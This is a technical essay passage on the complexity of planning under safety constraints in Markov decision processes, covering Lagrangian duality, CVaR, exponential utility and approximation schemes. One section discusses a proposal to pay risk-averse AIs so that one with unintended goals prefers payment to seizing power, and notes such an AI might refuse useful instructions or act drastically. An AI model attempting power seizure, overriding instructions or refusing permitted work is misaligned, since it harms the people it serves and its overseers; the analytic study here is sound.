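For the two routes, L is 5 + 0.4λ if the robot always takes the safe route and 10 − 0.6λ if it always takes the fast one. The dual function is the larger of the two at each λ. It equals 10 at λ = 0, 8.8 at λ = 2 and 8.2 at λ = 8. Its minimum is 7, at λ = 5, where the two lines cross, and this matches the linear program's answer. This λ is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 lets the robot take the fast route half the time, which raises its expected reward from 7 to 7.5, or 5 per unit of cost.

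With a single constraint, a planner can find the Lagrange multiplier by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It picks a value, runs backward induction, and raises the value if the resulting policy exceeds the budget or lowers it if the policy is under budget. Twenty runs narrow the range by a factor of about a million. The planner then mixes the last policy that was over budget with the last one that was under it, in the proportion that meets the budget exactly. On a known map, planning with an average-cost budget therefore takes roughly twenty times as long as planning without one, and a bigger map does not by itself raise that factor.

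### When the two methods agree

The dual and the linear program match because of a general result. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the minimum of the dual function equals the best reward any randomized policy can achieve under the constraints. The proof requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

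Their proof uses the best reward as a function of the budget. In the example, a randomizing robot earns 5 + 5B for any budget B between 0 and 1, so the graph is a straight line. In general the graph is concave (it never bends upwards), because the agent can mix the best policies for two budgets and earn the average of their rewards at the average budget. For any point on a concave curve, there is a straight line through that point that the curve never rises above, and the slope of that line is the price.

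A deterministic robot earns 5 for every budget below 1 and 10 once the budget reaches 1. At a budget of 0.4 the dual still gives 7, because for any fixed Lagrange multiplier one of the two deterministic policies is optimal. The robot can earn only 5, so its duality gap is 2. A Lagrangian planner therefore cannot avoid the hardness of deterministic planning by choosing the right multiplier.

Slater's condition also bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound. For any policy that satisfies the constraint with slack, the multiplier is at most the reward the policy gives up compared with the constrained optimum, divided by the slack. The safe route gives up 2 and has a slack of 0.4, so the multiplier is at most 5, which is its actual value. As the slack shrinks towards zero,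 the bound grows without limit and the search for the multiplier becomes less reliable.

Paternain and colleagues add that their theorem does not by itself give a way to plan, because finding the best policy for a fixed Lagrange multiplier can be intractable. But an unconstrained agent has to solve the same kind of problem, so this difficulty does not put the constrained agent at a disadvantage. They also show that if a neural network can closely approximate every policy, using one adds only a small duality gap.

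The theorem does not cover some kinds of caution. For instance, an agent may know only a range for each transition probability and have to meet its budget in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of this problem in which the duality gap is positive unless the range is a single number. The worst case can differ between policies, so mixing two policies no longer gives the average of their rewards and costs.

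The guarantees are also weaker for limits on the tail of the cost distribution. Chow and colleagues apply the Lagrangian method to chance constraints and to limits on CVaR, but they prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves. Some of their algorithms also add the accumulated cost to the state.

### A price is not yet a policy

Even when the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier may not determine which policy the agent should follow. At λ = 5, the fast route earns 10 − 5 = 5 after the penalty, the same as the safe route. Every policy is therefore optimal, including "always fast", which exceeds the budget, and "always safe", which leaves it unused. The robot always takes the fast route if λ is lower and always takes the safe one if λ is higher, so no value of λ singles out the policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.4.

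Such ties are common. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often has only randomized ones. With the right Lagrange multipliers, both kinds of policy must be optimal, so they tie. The paper's example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a central one. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves this problem. For almost any pair of multipliers, the best policy is to stay in one outer region forever or to return to the centre as often as possible. The only exception is when both multipliers are 1, which makes every policy equally good.

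Ties matter most for agents that learn by trial and error, because they usually can't calculate the right mixture from a table. Many use primal-dual training, which alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The price goes up when cost exceeds the budget and down when cost is below it. The table shows the two-route robot starting from a price of 4.9, in the simplest case, where the robot switches to the better route at once and the price changes by the difference between cost and budget.

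| Round | Price | Fast route after charge | Choice | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | Fast | +0.6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Safe | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | Safe | −0.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | Fast | +0.6 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4.7 | Safe | −0.4 |

After round 5 the price is back at 4.9 and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the fast route on two trips out of five, so over the cycle its average cost is 0.4 and its average reward is 7. But the policy never converges, so if the operator stops training after round 4 and deploys the latest policy, the robot always takes the fast route and its cost is two and a half times the limit.

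Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found larger swings in primal-dual training, where the policy changes gradually. In their three-region problem, a price passed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The price kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. (Two years earlier, the same four researchers had offered the zero-gap theorem as support for primal-dual training. The theorem guarantees the right value, but the policy need not converge to the right one.)

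The simplest of several solutions is to save every policy produced during training and draw one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any policy drawn may violate the limit badly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep adjusting the Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the constraints, after training. They include the multipliers in the state and train one policy that responds to every value of them. During deployment, the agent updates the multipliers based on its recent behavior, so they track how far it is over or under each limit. The researchers prove that, over a long enough run, the agent meets its limits with probability one and earns a reward within a small margin of the optimum, and that a smaller step size shrinks this margin. In a simulation with four regions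 to patrol, all 100 test runs met the time requirement for every region.

Lu and colleagues break the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness, measured by the policy's entropy, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the two-route robot takes the fast route with probability 0.4 when the multiplier is about 5.04, and small changes in the multiplier now produce small changes in behaviour. On a problem that, like the robot's, has one state and two actions, they show that an existing primal-dual method oscillates, while their own settles on a policy that satisfies the constraint and loses no reward.

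Their fastest single-loop method for small state tables needs roughly (1/ε)^3.5 policy updates, up to a constant factor, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier method with comparable assumptions, limited to processes with a fixed end, has an exponent of 10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Both growth rates are polynomial, yet the difference between them would matter in practice.

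### Objections to randomness

McMahan argued for deterministic policies because people can predict them and other agents can coordinate with them. The linear program's policy may be randomized, which doesn't suit a designer who needs those properties, but the amount of randomness is often small. With one budget, the whole plan contains at most one random choice, and the agent could make it in advance and announce the result.

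If the robot makes the same trip many times, it may not need to flip a coin. It can repeat the fixed cycle in the table (fast, safe, safe, fast, safe), which meets the budget over every five trips. To do this, it has to remember its place in the cycle instead of choosing at random. A fixed cycle doesn't help if the limit applies to a single trip.

Randomness can also come from the environment. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study processes in which no single state has a positive probability of occurring next, as when the state includes an exact position or temperature. They prove that for every policy in such a process, some deterministic policy has the same expected reward and costs. The robot could take the fast route whenever the later digits of a sensor reading fall in the lowest 40% of their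 range. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses this result to train deterministic policies with a Lagrangian method, since the achievable combinations of reward and cost again form a convex set.

An engineer can replay such a policy and get the same action from the same reading, which is useful for testing. But a passenger who cannot see the sensor's later digits is no better off than if the policy flipped a coin. For that passenger, and for any designer who needs a predictable action on a single trip, the best available reward in the example is 5, and the hardness results for deterministic planning still apply.

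### Limits that hold after every history

The more serious objection is that an average can hide bad cases. The robot that earns 7 has a cost of 1 on four trips in ten and 0 on the other six, which averages to 0.4. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. Its risk of collision should be acceptable from that point on, as well as when calculated at the start of the day.

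Learning agents have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues distinguish soft violation, which lets rounds under budget make up for rounds over budget, from hard violation, which counts only the overruns. The robot in the table has a soft violation of zero over each cycle, but its hard violation grows by 1.2 every five rounds.

Gan and Mandal's answer is to apply a limit again after every possible history. In a subprocess-constrained MDP, each state s has a threshold θ(s). Whenever the agent arrives in s, by whatever path, its expected discounted cost from then on must be at most θ(s). (Discounting multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power of t, for some γ below 1.)

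Their three-state example shows why such an agent may need memory. The process starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃ and then ends. In s₃ the agent chooses between action a, with no reward or cost, and action b, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states. The agent could be a robot that sets out with glassware or books and comes to a junction with a bumpy shortcut.

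A stationary policy must treat every arrival at the junction alike. Any chance of taking the shortcut would break the limit for the glassware, so the robot never takes it and earns nothing. A robot that remembers its load takes the shortcut only with books and earns γ/2 on average, or 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that ignored its load and took the shortcut half the time would also have met an ordinary limit of 0.45 on average cost. It would have earned the same 0.45, but shaken the glassware on half of its glassware trips.

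Finding the best stationary policy is also hard. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating it is NP-hard, including when the policy may exceed each limit by a small amount. Letting the stationary policy randomize doesn't help. The proof uses 3-satisfiability, much like the proof for agents that avoid variance without tracking their total. In both proofs, the agent has to treat a variable the same way whichever clause it came from, so a good policy corresponds to a good truth assignment.

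The proof starts from a version of the puzzle in which either some assignment satisfies every clause, or none satisfies more than a share slightly above 7/8. This gap carries over to the reward, so approximation doesn't get around the problem. But the gap is only about an eighth, so the proof does not rule out a fast planner that gives up more than about that share of the attainable reward.

Letting policies use memory removes both problems. This is surprising, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so writing down a history-dependent policy could be infeasible. Gan and Mandal's method, value-set iteration, avoids writing it down by keeping, for each state, the set of all pairs of future reward and future cost that some permitted policy can achieve from there.

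In the three-state example, the set for s₃ contains every pair (x, x) with x between 0 and 1, which the agent achieves by taking the shortcut with probability x. One step earlier, discounting turns these pairs into (0.9x, 0.9x). The threshold in s₁ rules out all of them except (0, 0), while in s₂ they all remain. The best the agent can do from the start is the average of (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), which is (0.45, 0.45).

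For processes with loops, the method starts with a set for each state that is certainly too large. It then repeatedly removes every pair whose cost is over the threshold and every pair that the agent could not achieve by mixing actions and continuing with pairs from the current sets of the next states. Gan and Mandal prove that the sets converge to the correct ones.

The agent then keeps a target pair as it acts. At each step it solves a small linear program, which gives probabilities for its actions and a new target for each state it might reach next. A robot loaded with books has the target (0.9, 0.9). At the junction this becomes (1, 1), so the robot takes the shortcut. The target is all the agent has to remember about the past, however long the run.

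Exact sets can become too complicated to store, so the practical version rounds them to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, this version runs in time polynomial in the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ. The resulting policy earns within ε of the best policy that satisfies every limit exactly, and it exceeds each limit by at most δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 and a permitted overrun of 0.2, the grid has about four million points for each state. A second kind of cost would raise this to about eight billion, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of costs. Gan and Mandal's program searches only for the corners of each set, and their published demonstration has four states and five actions. The method also needs a known model of the environment. The method shows that the problem is tractable in theory, but there is little evidence yet about the overhead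 on a task of realistic size.

The new limits also only partly answer the objection. They apply to expected future cost, so a single unlucky run can still go over. With a threshold of 0.4 at the start, for example, the two-route robot could still take the fast route four times in ten. The limits also ignore cost already incurred, so they don't tighten after a robot breaks something. An operator who wants the running total to stay within budget on every run needs an anytime constraint, and randomness doesn't help with that.

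### Hardness that comes from the policy class

The hardness of safe planning depends on the class of policies as well as the constraint, so changing the class can make planning tractable under the same constraint. Planning with a limit on average cost is NP-hard for deterministic policies but takes polynomial time for randomized ones. Planning with subprocess limits is NP-hard for stationary policies, even approximately, but tractable for policies with memory if small violations are acceptable. In both cases the larger class is easier to search, because deterministic policies must make all-or-nothing choices and stationary policies must make the same choice after different histories.

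Other constraints, such as keeping variance low or respecting two strict anytime budgets, make planning hard in every policy class, even when policies can use both randomness and memory. In these cases the hardness does come from the safety requirement, and a designer can avoid it only by weakening the requirement or accepting an approximation.

Whether the first kind of hardness handicaps a safe agent depends on what else its designer requires. An agent that only maximizes expected reward loses nothing by being deterministic and memoryless. So if a company requires all its agents to be both, perhaps to make them easier to test, only the constrained ones lose reward and become harder to plan for. In the two-route example, the company's safe robot would earn 5, while a rival without the cost limit would earn 10. The cost limit accounts for 3 of that difference, and the ban on randomizing accounts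 for the other 2.

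## The reply that risk aversion can be given a tractable form

Planning for low variance or a high value-at-risk (VaR) is hard even when policies may use randomness and memory. But a designer can define caution differently, and under at least one definition planning is about as easy as maximizing the average return. If that definition is good enough for safety, the hardness proofs only show that some measures of risk are a poor choice.

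### Exponential utility

A utility function assigns a value to each possible total reward, and the agent maximizes its average utility instead of its average reward. Exponential utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw)

where w is the total and k is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. The curve flattens as w rises, so a gain of 50 adds less utility than a loss of 50 takes away.

If k = 0.01, an agent choosing between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing takes the 40, although the gamble pays 50 on average. The certain 40 has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.330. Receiving 100 has a utility of about 0.632 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, so the gamble's average utility is about 0.316. A certain payment of about 38 would be as good to the agent as the gamble, and economists call this figure the gamble's certainty equivalent.

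To maximize the average of u, a planner can minimize the average of e^(−kw). The total w is a sum of rewards, and the exponential turns the sum into a product:

e^(−k(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)) = e^(−kr₁) · e^(−kr₂) · e^(−kr₃)

Backward induction therefore still works, with multiplication in place of addition:

M(h, s) = min over a of [ e^(−k · r(h, s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(h+1, s′) ]

M(h, s) is the lowest average of e^(−kw) that the agent can achieve if w counts only the reward from step h onward. It equals 1 after the last step. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the next states. Howard and Matheson established this multiplicative version in 1972, according to *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*.

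Suppose the agent first receives 100 or nothing with equal probability, and then faces the choice above. The planner starts with the choice. The certain 40 scores 0.670 and the gamble scores 0.684. Lower is better, so the planner enters 0.670 in the table. One step earlier, the random payment contributes an average factor of 0.684. The product is 0.458, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 78, the sum of 38 for the random payment and 40 for the choice.

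The planner does not have to track the outcome of the first payment. If the agent has already collected w, the score of every remaining plan is multiplied by the same factor e^(−kw), so their ranking stays the same. After collecting 500, for example, the agent compares 0.00452 for the certain 40 with 0.00461 for the gamble, and still takes the 40 because the lower score is better. An agent whose utility was the square root of its total would take the 40 if it had nothing and the gamble if it had 500, so its planner would have to include the running total in the state.

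Like the ordinary table, the multiplicative table has H × S entries and takes on the order of H·S²·A operations to fill, so planning takes polynomial time, up to rounding. For moderate risks, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance. For the even chance of 100 or nothing, that formula gives 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, against a true value of 38. A designer who wants to penalize variance can therefore often get nearly the same behaviour from this objective, which is easy to plan for.

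The two objectives give very different values when the bad outcomes are severe. For the larger robot described earlier, when accidents return −1,000, the mean minus k/2 times the variance is −246, but the certainty equivalent under exponential utility is about −700. A designer worried about accidents may well prefer the second objective.

### Precision, discounting and endless tasks

Powers of e are irrational, so a computer has to round them, and they can be extremely small. If the total reward is 100,000 and k is 0.01, the table contains e^(−1,000), which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent. Storing logarithms solves this. The rounding errors then at most add up from step to step, so the planner can approximate the best certainty equivalent as closely as needed in polynomial time, even if the rewards have many digits. Deciding which of two nearly tied plans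 is strictly better may take far more precision, and it appears to be unsettled whether a planner can always do that in polynomial time.

Discounting makes the agent less cautious over time. If a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, its coefficient in the exponent is kγ^t instead of k. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coefficient falls from 0.01 to about 0.001 after 22 steps. The even chance of 100 or nothing is then worth about 49, so the agent takes the gamble, although earlier it would have taken the 40. The best policy therefore depends on the time step even if the environment never changes. This requires no extra computation when the horizon is fixed, because the table already has an entry for each step. If there is no fixed horizon, the planner can stop the calculation at a distant step and ignore the small remainder.

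If a task has no fixed end and no discounting, the average of e^(−kw) may be infinite. Suppose a robot repeats a repair until it works, and each attempt costs 10 and succeeds half the time. The average total cost is 20. But if k is above about 0.07, e^(−kw) more than doubles with each failure while the probability of getting that far halves, so the average is infinite and the robot treats the repair as infinitely bad.

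### An AI that is cautious about its own money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, proposes training AI systems toward exponential utility. This is meant to protect people from an AI that turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has little to lose, so Forethought suggests paying AIs for their work and making them risk-averse enough to prefer the payment to an attempt to seize power.

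In the proposal's main example, k is 0.01, and the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of paying it as promised if it cooperates. Utility can never exceed 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5, however much the AI would gain. The expected utility of cooperating for a promised payment of x dollars is 0.51 × u(x), which exceeds 0.5 when x is at least about $394.

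Economists call exponential utility "constant absolute risk aversion", or CARA, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Forethought wants this property so that AIs don't become bolder as they get richer, and so that trainers can tell whether a choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. The same property lets a planner ignore the running total. Among expected-utility maximizers, only CARA and risk-neutral agents have it, so a designer who chooses another risk-averse utility function needs a planner that tracks the total.

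Forethought concedes that maximizing expected utility is in general computationally intractable, and that real AIs can at best approximate it. This is compatible with the Bellman equation above, which applies only if the planner has a complete table of states of manageable size. The concession does little to weaken the proposal, which doesn't require exact planning. An AI with messy preferences would be good enough if it generally preferred a modest salary it was likely to receive to a rebellion that was less likely to succeed.

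The proposal is weaker evidence about cautious planning than it looks, because the AI is averse to risk in its own resources and not in the results of its work. An AI could be very careful with its own salary while taking reckless risks in running its employer's warehouse. Forethought also derives a rule for paying AIs during training so that every point of task reward adds the same amount to the AI's utility. Under this rule, the AI is risk-neutral about task reward even though it remains risk-averse about its own resources.

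Suppose that each point adds 0.01, that k is 0.01 and that the AI starts with nothing. It then receives $28.77 for 25 points and $69.31 for 50. An even chance of 50 points or none gives it an average utility of 0.25, exactly the utility of the $28.77 it would get for a certain 25. The AI is risk-averse about dollars and risk-neutral about points, and the policy that maximizes its expected utility is the one that maximizes expected task reward. (The rule needs a cap on rewards. In this example no payment could be large enough for 100 points, since utility never reaches 1.)

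Risk aversion adds no planning overhead for an AI paid in this way, but it also doesn't make the AI take extra care in its task. The employer could design the payments to encourage other attitudes, as Forethought notes, but the difficulty of planning would then depend on the payments. If the employer paid a fixed bonus for reaching a target total and nothing otherwise, the AI would have to maximize the probability of reaching the target, which is NP-hard.

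### Conditional value-at-risk of a total

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is closer to what many designers want, because it depends only on the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the designer can choose α. By the formula from the introduction, CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds η, of η minus the average shortfall divided by α, where the shortfall is the amount by which the total falls below η. For a fixed η, only the average shortfall depends on the policy. The planner can therefore solve an inner problem, minimizing the average shortfall for a given η, and an outer one, choosing the best η.

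The inner problem needs the running total, because the same final reward may or may not close the gap to the threshold. If g is the amount still missing, the lowest average shortfall is

D(h, s, g) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · D(h+1, s′, g − r(h, s, a))

and after the last step it is g or zero, whichever is larger. One pass of backward induction fills the table for every g, so the outer search only has to compare η − D(1, s₁, η)/α for different values of η, where s₁ is the starting state.

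For example, a courier robot starts half of its mornings at office A and half at office B. At B it earns 7. At A it chooses between 4 for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. The designer wants the highest CVaR at the 50% level. With a threshold of 7, B has no shortfall. At A the certain 4 falls short by 3 and the coin toss by 3.5 on average, so the planner chooses the certain 4. The average shortfall over both offices is then 1.5, and the formula gives 7 − 1.5/0.5 = 4. No other threshold gives more. This matches the average over the worst half of mornings, which are the ones at A and all earn 4. With the coin toss, the worst half would be an even mix of 0 and 7, averaging 3.5.

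If rewards are whole numbers, this method is pseudo-polynomial, like the others that track a running total. If the rewards can have many digits, the exact problem is NP-hard even when the agent has no actions to choose, because a program that calculated CVaR quickly could also solve the partition problem quickly. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each integer in the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, whether the agent receives it or nothing. There are 64 equally likely totals. Multiplying the CVaR at level m/64 by m gives the sum of the m lowest totals, and subtracting the same sum for m − 1 leaves the m-th lowest. The program could therefore look up any position in the ordered list of totals, and by repeatedly halving that list it could find out whether 5, half the sum of the integers, is one of them. For 100 integers this takes about 100 lookups, even though there are about 10³⁰ totals.

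### Final results and long-run averages

The running total is unnecessary if the agent's reward doesn't build up along the way. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study two such cases. In weighted reachability, the agent earns a single reward that depends on which target state it reaches first. In mean payoff, the agent is evaluated on its long-run average reward per step. They prove that in both cases a planner can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets a CVaR constraint, even with added constraints on the mean and the VaR.

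For weighted reachability, the planner solves a linear program for each possible final reward, using that reward as the threshold. Like the program for average-cost budgets, each one uses visit frequencies. It also has variables that pick out the worst fraction of final outcomes, and once the threshold is fixed, the average over that fraction is linear in these variables.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer conclude that a designer can add CVaR constraints "at no additional cost". That is true of the complexity class but not of the running time. With 1,000 different final rewards, the planner may have to solve 1,000 linear programs, while an agent that only maximizes the mean needs to solve one. The extra computation is large for a big model, though the number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of different rewards.

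With several kinds of reward, each with its own CVaR constraint, the problem becomes NP-hard. This is because choosing randomly between two policies can give a lower CVaR than either policy has alone. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. At the 20% level, both have a CVaR of 5. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, the worst 20% of runs consists of 5% that earn nothing and 15% that earn 5, so the CVaR falls to 3.75. A requirement of at least 5 therefore forces the agent to commit to one of the two policies. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use many such forced choices, each with its own kind of reward, to represent the variables of a 3-satisfiability problem.

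For weighted reachability, planning still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of reward types, so planning for a robot that has to track damage and delay is much easier than the worst case suggests. The exact complexity is unsettled for mean payoff with several types. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that this problem is NP-hard and that polynomial memory is enough to solve it when the constraints concern only CVaR and the mean.

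### Tracking a risk level instead of a total

When rewards are not whole numbers, a table of running totals may have no natural size. A popular alternative, published in 2015, replaces the running total with a risk level between 0 and 1, which fits on a grid however large the rewards are. The worst 10% of all runs may consist of, say, the worst 20% of the runs through one state and none of those through another. The planner therefore gives each next state its own level and looks for the least favourable way to divide the worst fraction among them.

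In 2023, Hau and colleagues found MDPs in which the resulting algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the method can miscalculate the CVaR of a given policy, even before it searches for a better one, and traces the failure to this earlier stage.

The courier robot shows how this happens. At the 50% level, the worst half might contain a share y of the mornings at A and 1 − y of those at B. For each y, the algorithm assumes the robot takes whichever action is best for that y. If y is 1, every morning at A counts, and the coin toss is better because it averages 5. If y is one half, the certain 4 is better. The least favourable share is five sixths, where the two actions tie and the calculated CVaR is 4.5. But no deterministic policy achieves a CVaR above 4. The calculated value is too high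 because the algorithm lets the robot choose a different action at A for each y, when it actually has to choose one. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the coin toss, the robot's actual CVaR is 3.5.

Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting level, so no algorithm can find one. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level a user might want, as methods that track the running reward already do. The best exact guarantee discussed here for the CVaR of total reward is therefore still the pseudo-polynomial one.

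### CVaR at every step

A designer can restore ordinary backward induction by applying CVaR separately at each step:

V(h, s) = max over a of CVaR of [ r(h, s, a) + V(h+1, s′) ]

The CVaR here is taken only over the next state s′. For each action, the planner sorts the next states by value and averages the worst fraction, so planning takes polynomial time and needs no running total. This objective, called iterated CVaR, differs from the CVaR of the total.

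Suppose a trip through a crowded corridor returns 10, but one trip in ten ends in a collision and returns −40 instead. At the 10% level, the CVaR of one trip is −40. The iterated CVaR of two trips is −80, as if both were certain to end in a collision, although that happens in only one run in a hundred. The CVaR of the two-trip total is −35. Over ten trips, the iterated CVaR is −400 and the CVaR of the total is about −42.

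If the robot could pay a courier 10 per trip to go in its place, a robot that maximizes iterated CVaR would pay every time and lose 100 over ten trips. A robot that maximizes the CVaR of the total would make all ten trips itself, which also earns 50 on average. Iterated CVaR avoids the larger planning table, but the robot forgoes a good deal of reward. Exponential utility avoids this discrepancy because taking its certainty equivalent step by step gives the same result as taking it once for the whole total, as the sum of 38 and 40 illustrated.

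### Whether the tractable measure is the right one

One objection is that safety requirements come from the world, so a designer can't replace one with another just because the new one is easier to plan for. This applies especially to exponential utility, which makes planning easier because the agent's choices don't depend on the running total. For the same reason, the agent can't enforce a budget, since it can't become more careful as the total approaches the limit.

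The delivery robot with a budget of one collision per shift could earn 19.4 only by choosing its second corridor based on the outcome of the first trip. A robot with exponential utility faces the same choice on both trips, however heavily the designer penalizes collisions, so it chooses the same corridor both times unless the two are tied. It either takes the crowded corridor twice and sometimes exceeds the budget, or takes the quiet one twice and earns 8. The designer could add a special penalty for the second collision, but the robot would then have to count collisions, which would require the larger table again.

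Exponential utility also applies the same risk-aversion parameter, k, to gambles of every size. With k = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1. Forethought gives the example of an AI that values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare this way might refuse useful instructions because of tiny risks, or do something far worse to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine exponential utility with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

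Neither raising nor lowering k solves the problem. At k = 0.1, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At k = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the payment needed to prevent a rebellion in the main example rises to about $3.94 million.

A designer who needs a limit on the probability of a bad outcome can get one from exponential utility, but the limit can be loose. The probability that the return is x or less is at most M · e^(kx), where M is the average of e^(−kw) under the chosen policy. For the version of the larger robot that returns −100 on its bad days, M is about 0.51, so the bound guarantees only that the chance of such a day is at most 19%, when the true chance is 5%. If the operator allowed 5% and relied on this bound, the planner would reject this policy even though it meets the limit,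 and would have to look for a more risk-averse one.

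## The reply that approximate solutions are enough

A planner that can't find the best permitted policy may still find one that is nearly as good. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) can find a selection within 1% of the best in polynomial time. If constrained planning problems have similar schemes, a safe agent need not lose much reward because of their hardness. How well this reply works depends on how many limits the agent has, and on whether the approximation error lowers its reward or lets it exceed those limits.

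### Demanding a reward at the lowest cost

For deterministic policies with a single budget, McMahan gives an FPTAS that starts by swapping the objective and the constraint. The planner looks for the lowest cost at which it can earn a given reward, instead of the highest reward within a cost budget. For the robot with three optional jobs, which earn 7, 5 and 5 and cause wear of 6, 5 and 5, this means finding the least wear at which it can earn a given total reward.

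| Reward demanded | Lowest wear |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 11 |
| 17 | 16 |

With a wear budget of 10, the highest demand the robot can meet is 10, so 10 is also the best permitted reward. The planner doesn't need this figure in advance, because it calculates the least wear needed to meet each demand and then picks the highest demand that fits the budget.

To do this with backward induction, the planner includes the demand in the state. An agent in state s with demand v chooses an action and also sets a new demand v(s′) for each state it might reach next. The choice is valid if the immediate reward and the average of the new demands together cover the old one:

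r(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ v

Suppose a robot has a demand of 10 and takes an action that earns 4. It is then equally likely to find a clear floor or a cluttered one, so its new demands must average at least 6. It could demand 6 on both floors. If the table lists the wear from earning 6 as 1 on the clear floor and 5 on the cluttered one, the average wear is 3. The robot could instead demand 12 on the clear floor, for wear of 2, and nothing on the cluttered one, for an average wear of 1. The planner chooses the second option and records its wear.

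Setting the demands is a knapsack problem. With ten possible next states and 100 possible demands for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. The planner avoids listing them by going through the next states one at a time and tracking only how much of the demand it has covered. This is the standard method for the knapsack problem, and it works if the planner can also combine the costs of the next states one at a time. For a limit on average cost, it adds the costs, weighted by probability. For an almost-sure or anytime limit, it takes the highest cost, so the two options above would have costs of 5 and 2.

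One obstacle remains, which is that the number of different demands can grow exponentially. The planner therefore rounds demands and partial sums down to multiples of a small unit:

δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1)

Each of the H steps can involve up to S + 1 roundings, and this unit is small enough to keep their combined effect below ε.

Rounding the rewards can reduce what the robot earns, but it never makes the robot exceed its budget. Suppose the wear budget is 6 and a simpler planner rounds each job's reward down to a multiple of 5. All three jobs now appear worth 5, so the planner picks one that causes wear of 5. The robot earns 5 when it could have earned 7, but it stays within its budget because the planner never rounded the wear. McMahan proves that the full scheme either correctly reports that no permitted policy exists or returns one that stays within the budget and earns within ε of the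 best deterministic policy.

The guarantee covers one constraint, which can be an expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint. A second version handles extremely large rewards, provided none is negative. It rounds to powers of a number slightly above 1 and loses at most a fraction ε of the best reward.

### A very large polynomial

The running time of McMahan's scheme is of order H⁷·S⁵·A·r³/ε³, where r is the largest reward for a single action. Backward induction without a constraint takes on the order of H·S²·A operations. If the agent may lose a fraction x of the most it could conceivably earn, which is H·r, then dividing one figure by the other gives an overhead of

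(H · S / x)³

For the introduction's table of 1,000 states and 100 steps, with a permitted loss of 1%, this factor is 10²¹. If each action could lead to only three next states, a similar calculation would still give about 10¹³. A problem with 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps takes about 10,000 operations without a constraint. Adding a constraint, with a permitted loss of 10%, raises this to about 10¹³ operations, which would take nearly three hours at a billion operations per second.

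These figures ignore constant factors and describe the worst case. McMahan also mentions a variant with a quadratic speed-up and leaves open whether a much faster scheme exists. Still, the result mainly shows that the difficulty doesn't grow exponentially, and it doesn't give the operator of a large warehouse a usable planner.

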